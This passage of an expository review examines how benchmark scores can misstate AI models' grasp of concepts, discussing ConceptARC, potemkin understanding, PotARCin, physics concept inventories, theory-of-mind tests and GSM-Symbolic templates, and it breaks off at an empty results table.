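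In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill when it had help, and never bounced otherwise. When they changed which scene had the bounce, the babies tended to choose the character from that scene. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly between the two characters. The 2007 team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The 2007 team had run controls, but not for the bounce, and a tester can only control for cues that somebody has thought of.

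### ConceptARC

Mitchell's own group applied several of these principles to the type of puzzle used in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019 as a test of humanlike reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. After a 2024 competition, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% with low computing effort and 88% with high effort. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

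*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines what explains such scores. The researchers used ConceptARC, a simpler collection that isolates 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below. It has 480 test grids, 30 for each concept. They tested o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received the grids either as images or as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each digit standing for a colour. In some runs the models could also write and execute Python programs. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as pictures.

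The table gives the percentage of grids each solver got exactly right on the first try, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

o3 looks slightly better than people at these concepts when judged on text alone, but almost incapable of using them when judged on images without Python. Formatting also affects scores. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids that Claude had written in the wrong layout, its text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about level with people. The same allowance made no difference to o3's score.

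### One puzzle, two rules

Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule, and graded the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the example pairs but relies on something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, each example reduces a line of coloured cells to a single cell. The intended rule is to keep the colour in the middle. A human participant stated this rule, and so did o3, working from text with Python available. In the same setting, Claude gave a different rule: find the digits that appear least often, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the second, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits every example and gave the right answer on the test grid. Gemini stated a very similar rule and also got the right answer.

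The rules agree on many lines but not on all of them, as these made-up lines show.

| Colours | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | red | red |
| green, green, orange, green, green | 3 3 7 3 3 | orange | orange |
| blue, grey, green | 1 5 3 | grey | green |

In the first line, every digit appears once, so Claude's rule takes the second smallest, which happens to be in the middle. Replacing red with grey puts a 5 in the middle, so the second smallest digit is now 3 and the rule picks green. For someone looking at the colours, the first and third lines pose the same problem. The digits are arbitrary labels, and a rule that depends on their numerical order has little to do with being in the middle.

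Unintended rules can also produce the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the colour digits, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

### How often the score misled

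The rules for the grids that each solver got right divided as follows (in percent). The models worked from text at medium effort with Python, and the people worked from pictures.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

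About 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that missed the concept, compared with about 7% for people. In this respect, o3's text score overstates its grasp of the concepts.

With images, the scores understated the models' abilities instead. Using Python, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them. Gemini got 5.8% right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%, and Claude got 6.9% right and stated it for 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so visual errors lowered their scores even when they had found the rule. These errors don't fully explain the low scores, since o3 also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text, where it did so for about 57% of the puzzles. Some of that difference may also come from poor vision, because a model that misreads the examples will have trouble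 finding their rule.

Both kinds of error can affect a single concept. On puzzles about cleaning up a grid, o3 scored 47% when given text input and access to Python, while people scored 89%. On counting puzzles, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. Counting puzzles often need only a short row as the answer, whereas cleaning up requires reproducing most of a large grid, and Beger and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to write out complex grids. But cleaning up also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules, so the low score probably reflects more than difficulty copying the grid.

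### How far to trust the comparison

The rules are useful evidence only if they are at least partly faithful, meaning that they reflect how the models got their answers. The stated rule matched the accompanying grid in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. The rules are therefore a reasonable guide, although a model could still have come up with a matching rule after producing its answer.

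Grading the rules took judgement, and when four team members independently graded the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. The models' rules also varied from run to run. In three runs on 48 test grids, the overall proportions stayed steady, but the same model's rule got the same grade all three times on only about 55% of the grids. So Claude might well state the intended rule for the middle colour on another run.

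The human figures are less complete. The earlier study collected rules only from people who had solved the puzzle, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule but made a mistake in drawing the grid. Even among the solved puzzles, nearly 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to grade. If all of those people had missed the concept, the human share of misses would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. This is unlikely, because about nine in ten of the gradable human rules were the intended ones, but the true difference between people and o3 could still be smaller than the reported figures suggest.

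People also never saw the digits. They might have noticed numerical patterns too if they had been given rows of numbers, but no one has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score on the text version to humanlike abstraction. That seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than a general difference between people and models.

Several rules can fit a puzzle's two or three examples, and nothing in the puzzle shows which one its designer preferred. ARC is based partly on the assumption that people prefer simple rules about objects. A model that uses another valid rule hasn't made a mistake. It has found a real pattern, and in some scientific work researchers want unfamiliar patterns. The unintended rule becomes a problem when someone relies on the score to predict what the model will do with a new set of colours.

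The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may state intended rules more often. Beger and colleagues ran a small check on a later model, GPT-5.2, using the original ARC puzzles and their harder successors, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&". Over two runs, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67% on the original puzzles, and from about 23% to 17% and 13% on the harder ones. Beger and colleagues suspect that training has made the model rely too much on the digits. Alternatively, rows of punctuation may be harder for it to read, which would be a task demand and not a shortcut. Asking the model to copy the symbol grids, or to report the colour of a given cell, would help to show which explanation is right.

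### People as the yardstick

Comparing an AI system with people can help show whether a test is fair, but the result depends on which people take the test and how. On HANS, linguists did far better than people recruited online. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) add in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that people get tired over many trials, while an algorithm does not. People also can't set aside their other knowledge, so a driver watching for pedestrians still understands the street signs.

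Without a measured human baseline, evaluators can easily imagine that people always reason from principles. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence.

For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers, and gave them to 142 people and 46 language models. People averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

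Small changes in content greatly changed people's answers. In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people have to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The coffee is not on the stove, so it should get colder, and 79% of people said so. When "stew" replaced "coffee", fewer than 1% answered "colder", even though the stew was also on the table, where the stove would not heat it. In the terms used for models, "stew" is a surface cue, because stew and hot stoves so often go together.

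People might have assumed that the problem would mention the stove only if it mattered, as is sensible in ordinary conversation. That would be a task demand on people, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the coffee problem mentions the stove too. Carelessness doesn't explain the mistakes either. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the experiment with a second group, people tended to make the same mistakes when a problem reappeared later, and some wrote justifications for them.

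The same problems were hard for many models. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word's position to another's. They looked for heads that respond to the relation in a problem, such as north as opposed to south, and heads that respond to incidental content, such as a painting as opposed to a mountain, then tested the effect of switching each kind off. In Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers most closely matched people's, switching off the content heads quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Results across 15 models showed a similar pattern.

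Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as models. The evidence for models is stronger, because the experiment changed their inner workings directly. For people, the evidence is that their answers resemble the models' answers, and as Block's lookup table showed, very different processes can produce similar answers. The conclusion may not apply to the strongest models, which avoided many of the mistakes people make. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect those models to see how they did so.

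If depending on content shows that a model can't reason, it should show the same about people. Most people would also fail the stew problem under the working standard adopted earlier, which requires correct use across a stated range without relying on surface cues. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that these same people can reconsider and see that they were wrong. This suggests they have an ability that a quick choice between two answers doesn't reveal. A fair comparison would give models the same chance to reconsider before treating their mistakes as evidence that they lack the concept.

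## Stating a concept and using it

Long before language models, teachers had to distinguish students who understand a concept from those who can only recite it. One of their tools is the concept inventory, a multiple-choice test in which each question covers a core concept and the wrong answers appeal to students with particular misconceptions.

### The Force Concept Inventory

David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the best-known example, the Force Concept Inventory, in 1992. It has 30 questions about force and motion, and none of them requires mathematics, as *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) points out. The wrong options come from mistakes students actually make. For example, many people think that when a lorry hits a small car, the lorry exerts the larger force. By Newton's third law, the two forces are equal.

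The results surprised many physics teachers. Students who could calculate the forces in a textbook problem often chose the everyday answer when a question required no calculation. They had learned to put numbers into Newton's laws but not to use those laws to explain an ordinary collision.

*What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) reports that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer recommended the test for classifying misconceptions and evaluating teaching, but saw limited value in using it to place beginners in courses. Using it to grade a language model therefore goes well beyond its original purpose.

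Models' scores on the Force Concept Inventory have risen, though unevenly. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT got 18 of the 30 questions right, about what one would expect from a student who has just grasped the basics. Several of its mistakes were typical of students, such as choosing answers in which a pushed object immediately moves in the direction of the push, regardless of how it was already moving.

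GPT-4 later scored over 80%, but the version described in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) accepted only text, so testers had to put the inventory's pictures into words. In *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*, Reid and Galloway recorded 69% for GPT-4o, the same as an earlier study, and 86% for GPT-5.2. They also found that models sometimes output a confidence of 99% on questions they never got right.

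An average score can hide failures like these. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 of the questions, 100 times each, and allowed it to reply only with a letter. It averaged 76%, but it got eleven questions right every time and three wrong every time. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials.

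### An inventory no model had seen

The Force Concept Inventory has circulated for decades, so the models may have seen its questions in training, which may have raised these scores. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used a new inventory that had never been online, with 21 questions on relative motion, such as how fast something moves when seen from a boat. Three models answered each question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while 267 first-year physics students had averaged 62%. GPT-5.2 scored 73% without its reasoning mode and 85 to 86% with it. Memorised questions can't explain these scores, although the physics itself is standard textbook material.

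The models often made strange mistakes. In one question, Alice travels along a river by boat while a drone flies straight across it. The problem is whether the drone moves faster or slower relative to Alice than relative to someone sitting on a bridge. If the drone crosses at speed u and the boat moves at speed v, the drone's speed relative to Alice is √(u² + v²), which is always greater than u. About 84% of students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all 30 trials, each time answering that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. It described the drone in the drawing as flying partly along the river, and its physics was correct for that situation.

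Reading the drawing was a task demand here, and more reasoning did not help GPT-5.2 meet it. Its score on the question stayed near zero. Reasoning did help when the model's errors were in the physics. GPT-5.2 misjudged the path of a pendulum in free fall in 40% of trials without reasoning and in none with it.

Students and GPT-5.2 also tended to choose different wrong answers. On seven of the questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave its most common wrong answer in at least 23% of trials, and on none of the seven was this also the students' most common wrong answer. The two matched only on the four questions where it made fewer mistakes. Most of its errors came from misreading pictures, so they don't show that it has its own misconceptions about physics. But the test's designers chose the wrong options to catch students' misconceptions, and GPT-5.2 mostly chose them for other reasons.

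### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this concern into a formal argument about when a test designed for people is valid for a model.

One example of a concept is the haiku, defined here as a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, such as poems that might be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as an example of the concept (1) or not (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually have, including mistaken ones.

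Nobody can check a student's verdict on every poem, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so H is small and a few well-chosen questions are enough to test understanding. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that no one who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. Formally, S is a smallest set such that if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

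Here is a made-up example, in which people have only two ways of getting haiku wrong.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem? | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem? | Accepts a 4-6-4 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Yes | No | No |
| A person's mistake: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No |
| A person's mistake: any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model's mistake: three lines of at most seven syllables | Yes | No | Yes |

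The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because any person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation. The model rejects it for the wrong reason and then accepts the 4-6-4 poem. The question about the 4-6-4 poem is what Mancoridis and colleagues call a potemkin, a question that a model gets wrong despite having passed the keystone set for the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were said to be façades with nothing behind them.

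Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone set is a valid test for models if the ways models might interpret a concept are the same as the ways people might. It would be enough for every interpretation a model might have to be one that a person might have too. A model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does can still pass an exam that no person could pass without understanding the concept. BERT's word-overlap rule was probably a misunderstanding of this kind, since people's mistakes on HANS did not follow it.

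A high exam score predicts that a model will do well on similar exam questions, but any other conclusion drawn from the score is doubtful. For example, a model that passes a poetry exam may not be able to write a sonnet.

The argument is valid, and it explains why the Force Concept Inventory works so well for students. Its wrong options list the main mistakes in H. If a model has a mistake that isn't on the list, there may be no wrong option that matches it. The argument can't establish how often models have such mistakes.

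### Thirty-two concepts

To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly.

- **Classify:** say whether an example is an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
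- **Generate:** produce an example under given conditions, such as one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept, such as by completing a haiku with a missing part.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when asked to use the scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When then asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

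The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model fails after defining the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it for classification, because guessing at yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time and doubling sets the rate for guessing at 1. A model can't produce a sonnet by guessing, so the rates for generating and editing are the shares of wrong answers. The reported overall rates are 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Classification has the highest rate only because of the doubling. The models got about 27% of those questions wrong, which is still more than half the error rate of guessing.

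| Model | Classify, reported rate | Classify, share wrong | Generate, share wrong | Edit, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
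| All seven | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Some of these failures may have little to do with the concepts. In game theory, a model might have to write a table of payoffs in which every number is different and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A model could have the concept of Pareto optimality and still make a mistake with the numbers. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory generation task it attempted, but only 17% of the literary ones and 18% of those on psychological biases.

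The classification questions about biases had a different problem. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The answer key was a majority vote of three psychologists, so a model could lose marks on posts the psychologists disagreed about. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of these biases, but disagreed with the key on 31% of the posts.

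### Disagreeing with oneself

A model could fail these tasks because its interpretation of the concept is stable but mistaken, or because it has no stable interpretation. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. They call the share of mismatches incoherence, and again doubled it so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

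Across nine models, the average score was 0.22, a mismatch rate of 11%. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. The reasoning models did much better: o3-mini scored 0.03, DeepSeek-R1 0.04 and o1-mini 0.16. But written reasoning isn't necessary for consistency, since Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09 without it.

These low scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that potemkins come from incoherence. DeepSeek-R1's answers almost never contradicted each other, yet it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, doing no better overall than the much less consistent DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 may have stable misunderstandings, or it may have produced easy examples in the coherence test and then had trouble with the extra conditions in the other tasks.

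Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test. A model answers a question from the MMLU benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions on the same concept, answers them, and marks each answer in a separate query. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and marks that. Any mark that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. On average, about 31% of the marks were unexpected, and doubling this gives the reported rate of 0.62.

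Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is a lower bound on the true rate. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking is wrong, so the model has made a mistake. But the procedure misses any mistake where the model accepts its own wrong answer.

This is a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, but a mistake need not be a misunderstanding of the concept. The marker was told to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so a small slip in a sound answer could lead to a rejection. The model might also write an ambiguous question. When asked to spoil an answer, it might change something harmless, and the procedure would then count a potemkin even though the marker was right to accept the result. One correct answer to a four-option question is also too weak to serve as a keystone set, since a guess is right a quarter of the time.

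Even if every unexpected mark did involve a misunderstanding, the argument would show only that at least 31% of trials contain one. It would not justify doubling that figure to 62%.

The automatic test and the coherence test also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had by far the highest incoherence scores, but two of the three lowest rates on the automatic test. o3-mini showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.03 for incoherence and 0.66 on the automatic test. If both tests measured how well models grasp concepts, the same models should tend to do badly on both.

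### People who can define what they can't use

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. Critics object that students memorise definitions they can't apply. Results from the Force Concept Inventory support the critics, because physics students can often recite Newton's third law and still think that a lorry pushes harder than a car when the two collide. Under Mancoridis and colleagues' formal definition, a question isn't a keystone set if people can answer it correctly without understanding the concept. A model that defines a concept and then misuses it may therefore be making a mistake that people also make, in which case the word "potemkin" would not apply.

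Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this in a further analysis. To pass the keystone set, a model had to give a correct definition and several correct classifications. It counted as understanding the concept if it then got ten more classifications right. The larger keystone sets improved the results only modestly. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that gets 90% of such questions right would manage it only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

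The study also had no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they chose those examples to make that point. Many of the concepts are obscure. Anacoluthon, for instance, is a sudden break in a sentence's grammar for effect, and it is hard to guess how many people who can define it would also spot it in a poem.

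The study shows that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guarantee of correct use, but not whether it was a worse guarantee than a person's definition. A human control group would settle much of that question. If people who defined a concept correctly went on to classify, say, 95% of examples correctly, compared with the models' 72.5%, a definition would be weaker evidence of understanding when it came from a model. If people also got 72.5%, a correct definition would be a poor guarantee of correct use in people too.

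### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell, three members of the ConceptARC team, avoided some of these problems in *PotARCin* (September 2026) by replacing familiar concepts with rules that the model has to work out for itself. They took 400 public puzzles from the original ARC collection. The usual test requires one output grid for each puzzle, and they added five other uses of the same rule.

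1. **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule.
2. **Classification:** judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule. All five judgements must be right.
3. **Constrained generation:** make a new pair that follows the rule.
4. **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
5. **Inversion:** given an output grid, find an input grid that would produce it.

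For each puzzle, one program generates new examples and another applies the rule correctly, so scoring is automatic and doesn't require experts to vote on the answers.

On the usual test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84% to 89% of the puzzles right, while the openly available models MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 got 73% and 63%. The models passed all five additional uses on far fewer puzzles, from 21% for MiniMax to 58% for Gemini. Kimi did worst on the usual test but passed all five uses on 39% of the puzzles, about level with Claude's 38% and well ahead of MiniMax.

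The public puzzles may be in the models' training data, so Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new ones. On these, the models passed all five uses 1 to 8% of the time. Writing the program was the hardest (6 to 25% right), and inversion was the easiest (29 to 71%).

Wrong pairs based on human mistakes generally fooled the models most often. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs, and they usually accepted fewer of the pairs with a randomly recoloured patch or an output from another example. People's mistakes often come from a sensible but incorrect reading of the rule, which makes them hard to spot. The Force Concept Inventory takes its wrong options from students for the same reason.

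Beger and colleagues ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money, so more effort might raise these low scores. They had two or three team members other than the designer try each new puzzle, and kept it if at least one could produce the right output grid. Nobody measured how many people could pass all five uses, so this study also lacks a human baseline. As the ConceptARC study showed, several rules can fit the same examples, so a pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another valid one.

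A test of a concept is fair only over a range that the solver could reasonably have inferred. In one puzzle, the position of a grey cell in each row of a 3 × 3 grid determines the row's colour. An earlier project had written generators that extended many of the puzzles' rules, in this case to wider grids. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on puzzles extended in this way, only about 3% of the programs passed. They don't count this against the models, because the original examples didn't show how to extend the rules.

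### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for someone who understands the rule but makes occasional slips. Suppose a model passes each test on 85% of the puzzles. If its successes are independent, it will pass all five on about 44% of the puzzles (0.85^5). If it passes all five when it has a puzzle's rule and fails all five when it doesn't, it will pass all five on 85%.

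Beger and colleagues calculated the first of these figures for each model by multiplying its five pass rates, and called it the independence baseline. Every model did better than its baseline, by between 7 and 19 percentage points on the public puzzles. A model that could use a puzzle's rule in one way was therefore more likely to be able to use it in another. This could be because models sometimes acquire a reusable rule, or because some puzzles are easier than others in every respect.

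Beger and colleagues then tested whether changing the use reveals failures that repetition would miss. They chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses, and repeated each use ten times. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different uses, compared with 20.2% of trials with five attempts at the same use. The difference was statistically significant, and they recommend spending a fixed testing budget on different uses.

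The recommendation seems sensible, but the result mostly shows how unreliable GPT-5.4 was at repeating what it had already done. It had four fifths as many failures when the use stayed the same. The extra failures also depend on which uses are compared. If constrained generation is excluded, the two figures are nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

In two runs over the 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both runs. When given ten new versions of each of the 20 puzzles it had passed, it failed at least one version of 15 of them. Much of the apparent difference between uses may therefore be variation between attempts.

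### A result that is partly true by construction

The paper's strongest claim is that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. Because the definition is a program, Beger and colleagues could run it and compare its output with the model's other answers. In cases where the program was right on all of the puzzle's own examples, correct answers to the other tasks on the public puzzles agreed with the program 99.1% of the time, and wrong answers only 21.1%. On the new puzzles, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%.

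The low agreement follows almost entirely from how the cases were selected, so it is less damning than it looks. If the program carries out the rule perfectly, it gives the right verdict on every pair of grids, and any wrong answer must disagree with it. The expected agreement on wrong answers is therefore zero, whatever is going on inside the model. Similarly, if a student writes down the correct formula and then gets a sum wrong, the answer disagrees with the formula, but comparing the two teaches us nothing beyond the fact that the answer is wrong.

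The 21.1% is the part that isn't guaranteed. These programs were right on the puzzle's few examples but could be wrong on others. When a wrong answer agrees with such a program, the model may have consistently applied a slightly mistaken rule. This could be true of up to a fifth of the errors on public puzzles, so the figure is, if anything, evidence of some consistency.

Two other measurements would be more informative. The first compares how often a model fails the other tasks after writing a correct program with how often it fails them after writing an incorrect one. The second uses puzzles where the program is wrong. If the model's other answers break the rule in the same way as its program, it has a stable misreading of the rule. If they break it in unrelated ways, it probably has no settled rule.

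Many of the contradictions also have a simpler explanation. Each task began in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look back at the program it had written, as a person who had just written down a rule could. It had to work out the rule from the examples again every time, and on some attempts it may have failed. Testers could give the model its own program before asking it to classify or repair a pair, and see how many of the failures remain.

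### Knowing a belief and predicting an action

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran a test of this kind using beliefs instead of coloured grids. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* distinguishes explicit theory of mind, which is recognising what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, which is using that belief to predict or judge what they do. The explicit-to-applied gap is a model's accuracy on explicit questions minus its accuracy on applied ones.

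The gap is clearest on SimpleToM, a benchmark of two-sentence stories in which someone lacks a piece of information. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed pot of yoghurt that has gone mouldy inside. The model is asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the yoghurt or complain about it, and whether paying for it would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

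The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered 99.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions. Its average of 51.5% looks like guessing, but none of the three scores is close to it. The behaviour and judgement scores are so far below 50% that the model must have chosen wrong answers systematically. In the story about the yoghurt, it would say that the shopper doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will complain. When Saxena and colleagues read through the models' failures, they noticed this type of error, in which predictions often followed the facts of the story, including facts the character didn't know.

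The gap between scores on explicit and applied questions varied by benchmark. On SimpleToM, it ranged from 21 to 72 points across the three models tested. It was under 9 points on OpenToM, which has longer stories. On DynToM, which follows changing beliefs, Qwen 2.5 did slightly better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones.

Saxena and colleagues then tried to close it. The table shows Llama's accuracy on the SimpleToM questions about behaviour.

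| Help given to Llama 3.1 | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief extra training on a related question with its answer | 37.1% |
| A reminder about the character's mental state | 63.2% |
| A related question with its answer, placed in the prompt | 66.0% |
| The reminder and the extra training | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the reminder, which gave Llama no new information, since it could already answer correctly when asked what the character knew. This suggests that Llama often failed to use this information because nothing in the question prompted it to. But a model that merely stopped following the misleading facts and guessed would rise from 29% to 50%, so only the gain above 50% is evidence that it uses the character's belief.

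Help that improved one use of a concept could also worsen another. Including the answered question in the prompt more than doubled Llama's score on behaviour but lowered its score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. Worked examples from other kinds of story raised the judgement score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 3.1% to 42.2%, still below the score expected from guessing. Saxena and colleagues add that such examples may work partly by making one of the two answers seem more likely.

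They note that when help raises a score, the ordinary test has understated what the model can achieve, but the help may have supplied some of the missing ability. They also note that when one kind of help fails, another might still succeed. By the working standard adopted earlier, a model that predicts behaviour only after a reminder has the concept of belief over a narrower range than one that needs no reminder. The three models they tested had 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

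A reminder can't fix everything, even in these models. When Saxena and colleagues gave them a table of what each character in DynToM believed, felt and intended, the models still could not reliably work out what followed. On questions about changing beliefs, Qwen 2.5 got 42.2% right, Llama 22.0% and gpt-oss-20b 14.5%. Guessing would score about 13%, because these questions have seven or eight possible answers.

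## Changes that should leave the answer alone

If the Monty Hall host gets a new name and llamas replace the goats, the chance of winning by swapping is still 2/3. The renamed puzzle is an answer-preserving variant, a changed version of a problem that keeps the same correct answer or solution method. New names, new wording and irrelevant facts should not change the answer. New numbers may change it, but the same method should still produce it. A model that solves the original and fails the variant may depend on something irrelevant to the problem.

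### Making variants from a template

A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, which makes 62 toys in all. How many balls are in the tube? The answer is 14, because a missing part equals the total minus the other parts. This problem comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates that a computer can fill with new details. For the toys, it works like this:

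1. Replace the numbers with variables: x blocks, y animals, z rings, b balls and t toys. Names of people and things can become variables too.
2. Give each variable a range. Here x, y and z run from 5 to 100, b from 85 to 200, and t from 100 to 500.
3. State the conditions the values must meet. Here x + y + z + b = t. Other templates require a division to come out whole.
4. Write the answer as a formula: b = t − (x + y + z).
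5. Draw values that meet the conditions. With 40 blocks, 25 animals, 60 rings and 235 toys, the tube holds 110 balls.

Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten samples from each template, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

A model that solves the original but fails the new version may have memorised the original and its answer. It may instead have the right method but make mistakes when adding larger numbers. If the new version contains an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the blocks, that fact may have distracted it.

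A tester can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If only the names change, the arithmetic is as hard as before, so it can't explain a drop in accuracy. If the model writes a short program and a computer runs it, the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. To measure distraction, the tester can add an irrelevant fact to a version whose names and numbers are already new, so that memory is unlikely to help with or without the fact.

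### Kiwis and inflation

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models, most of them small. They also made a set of problems with an extra clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that six of the models got right.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
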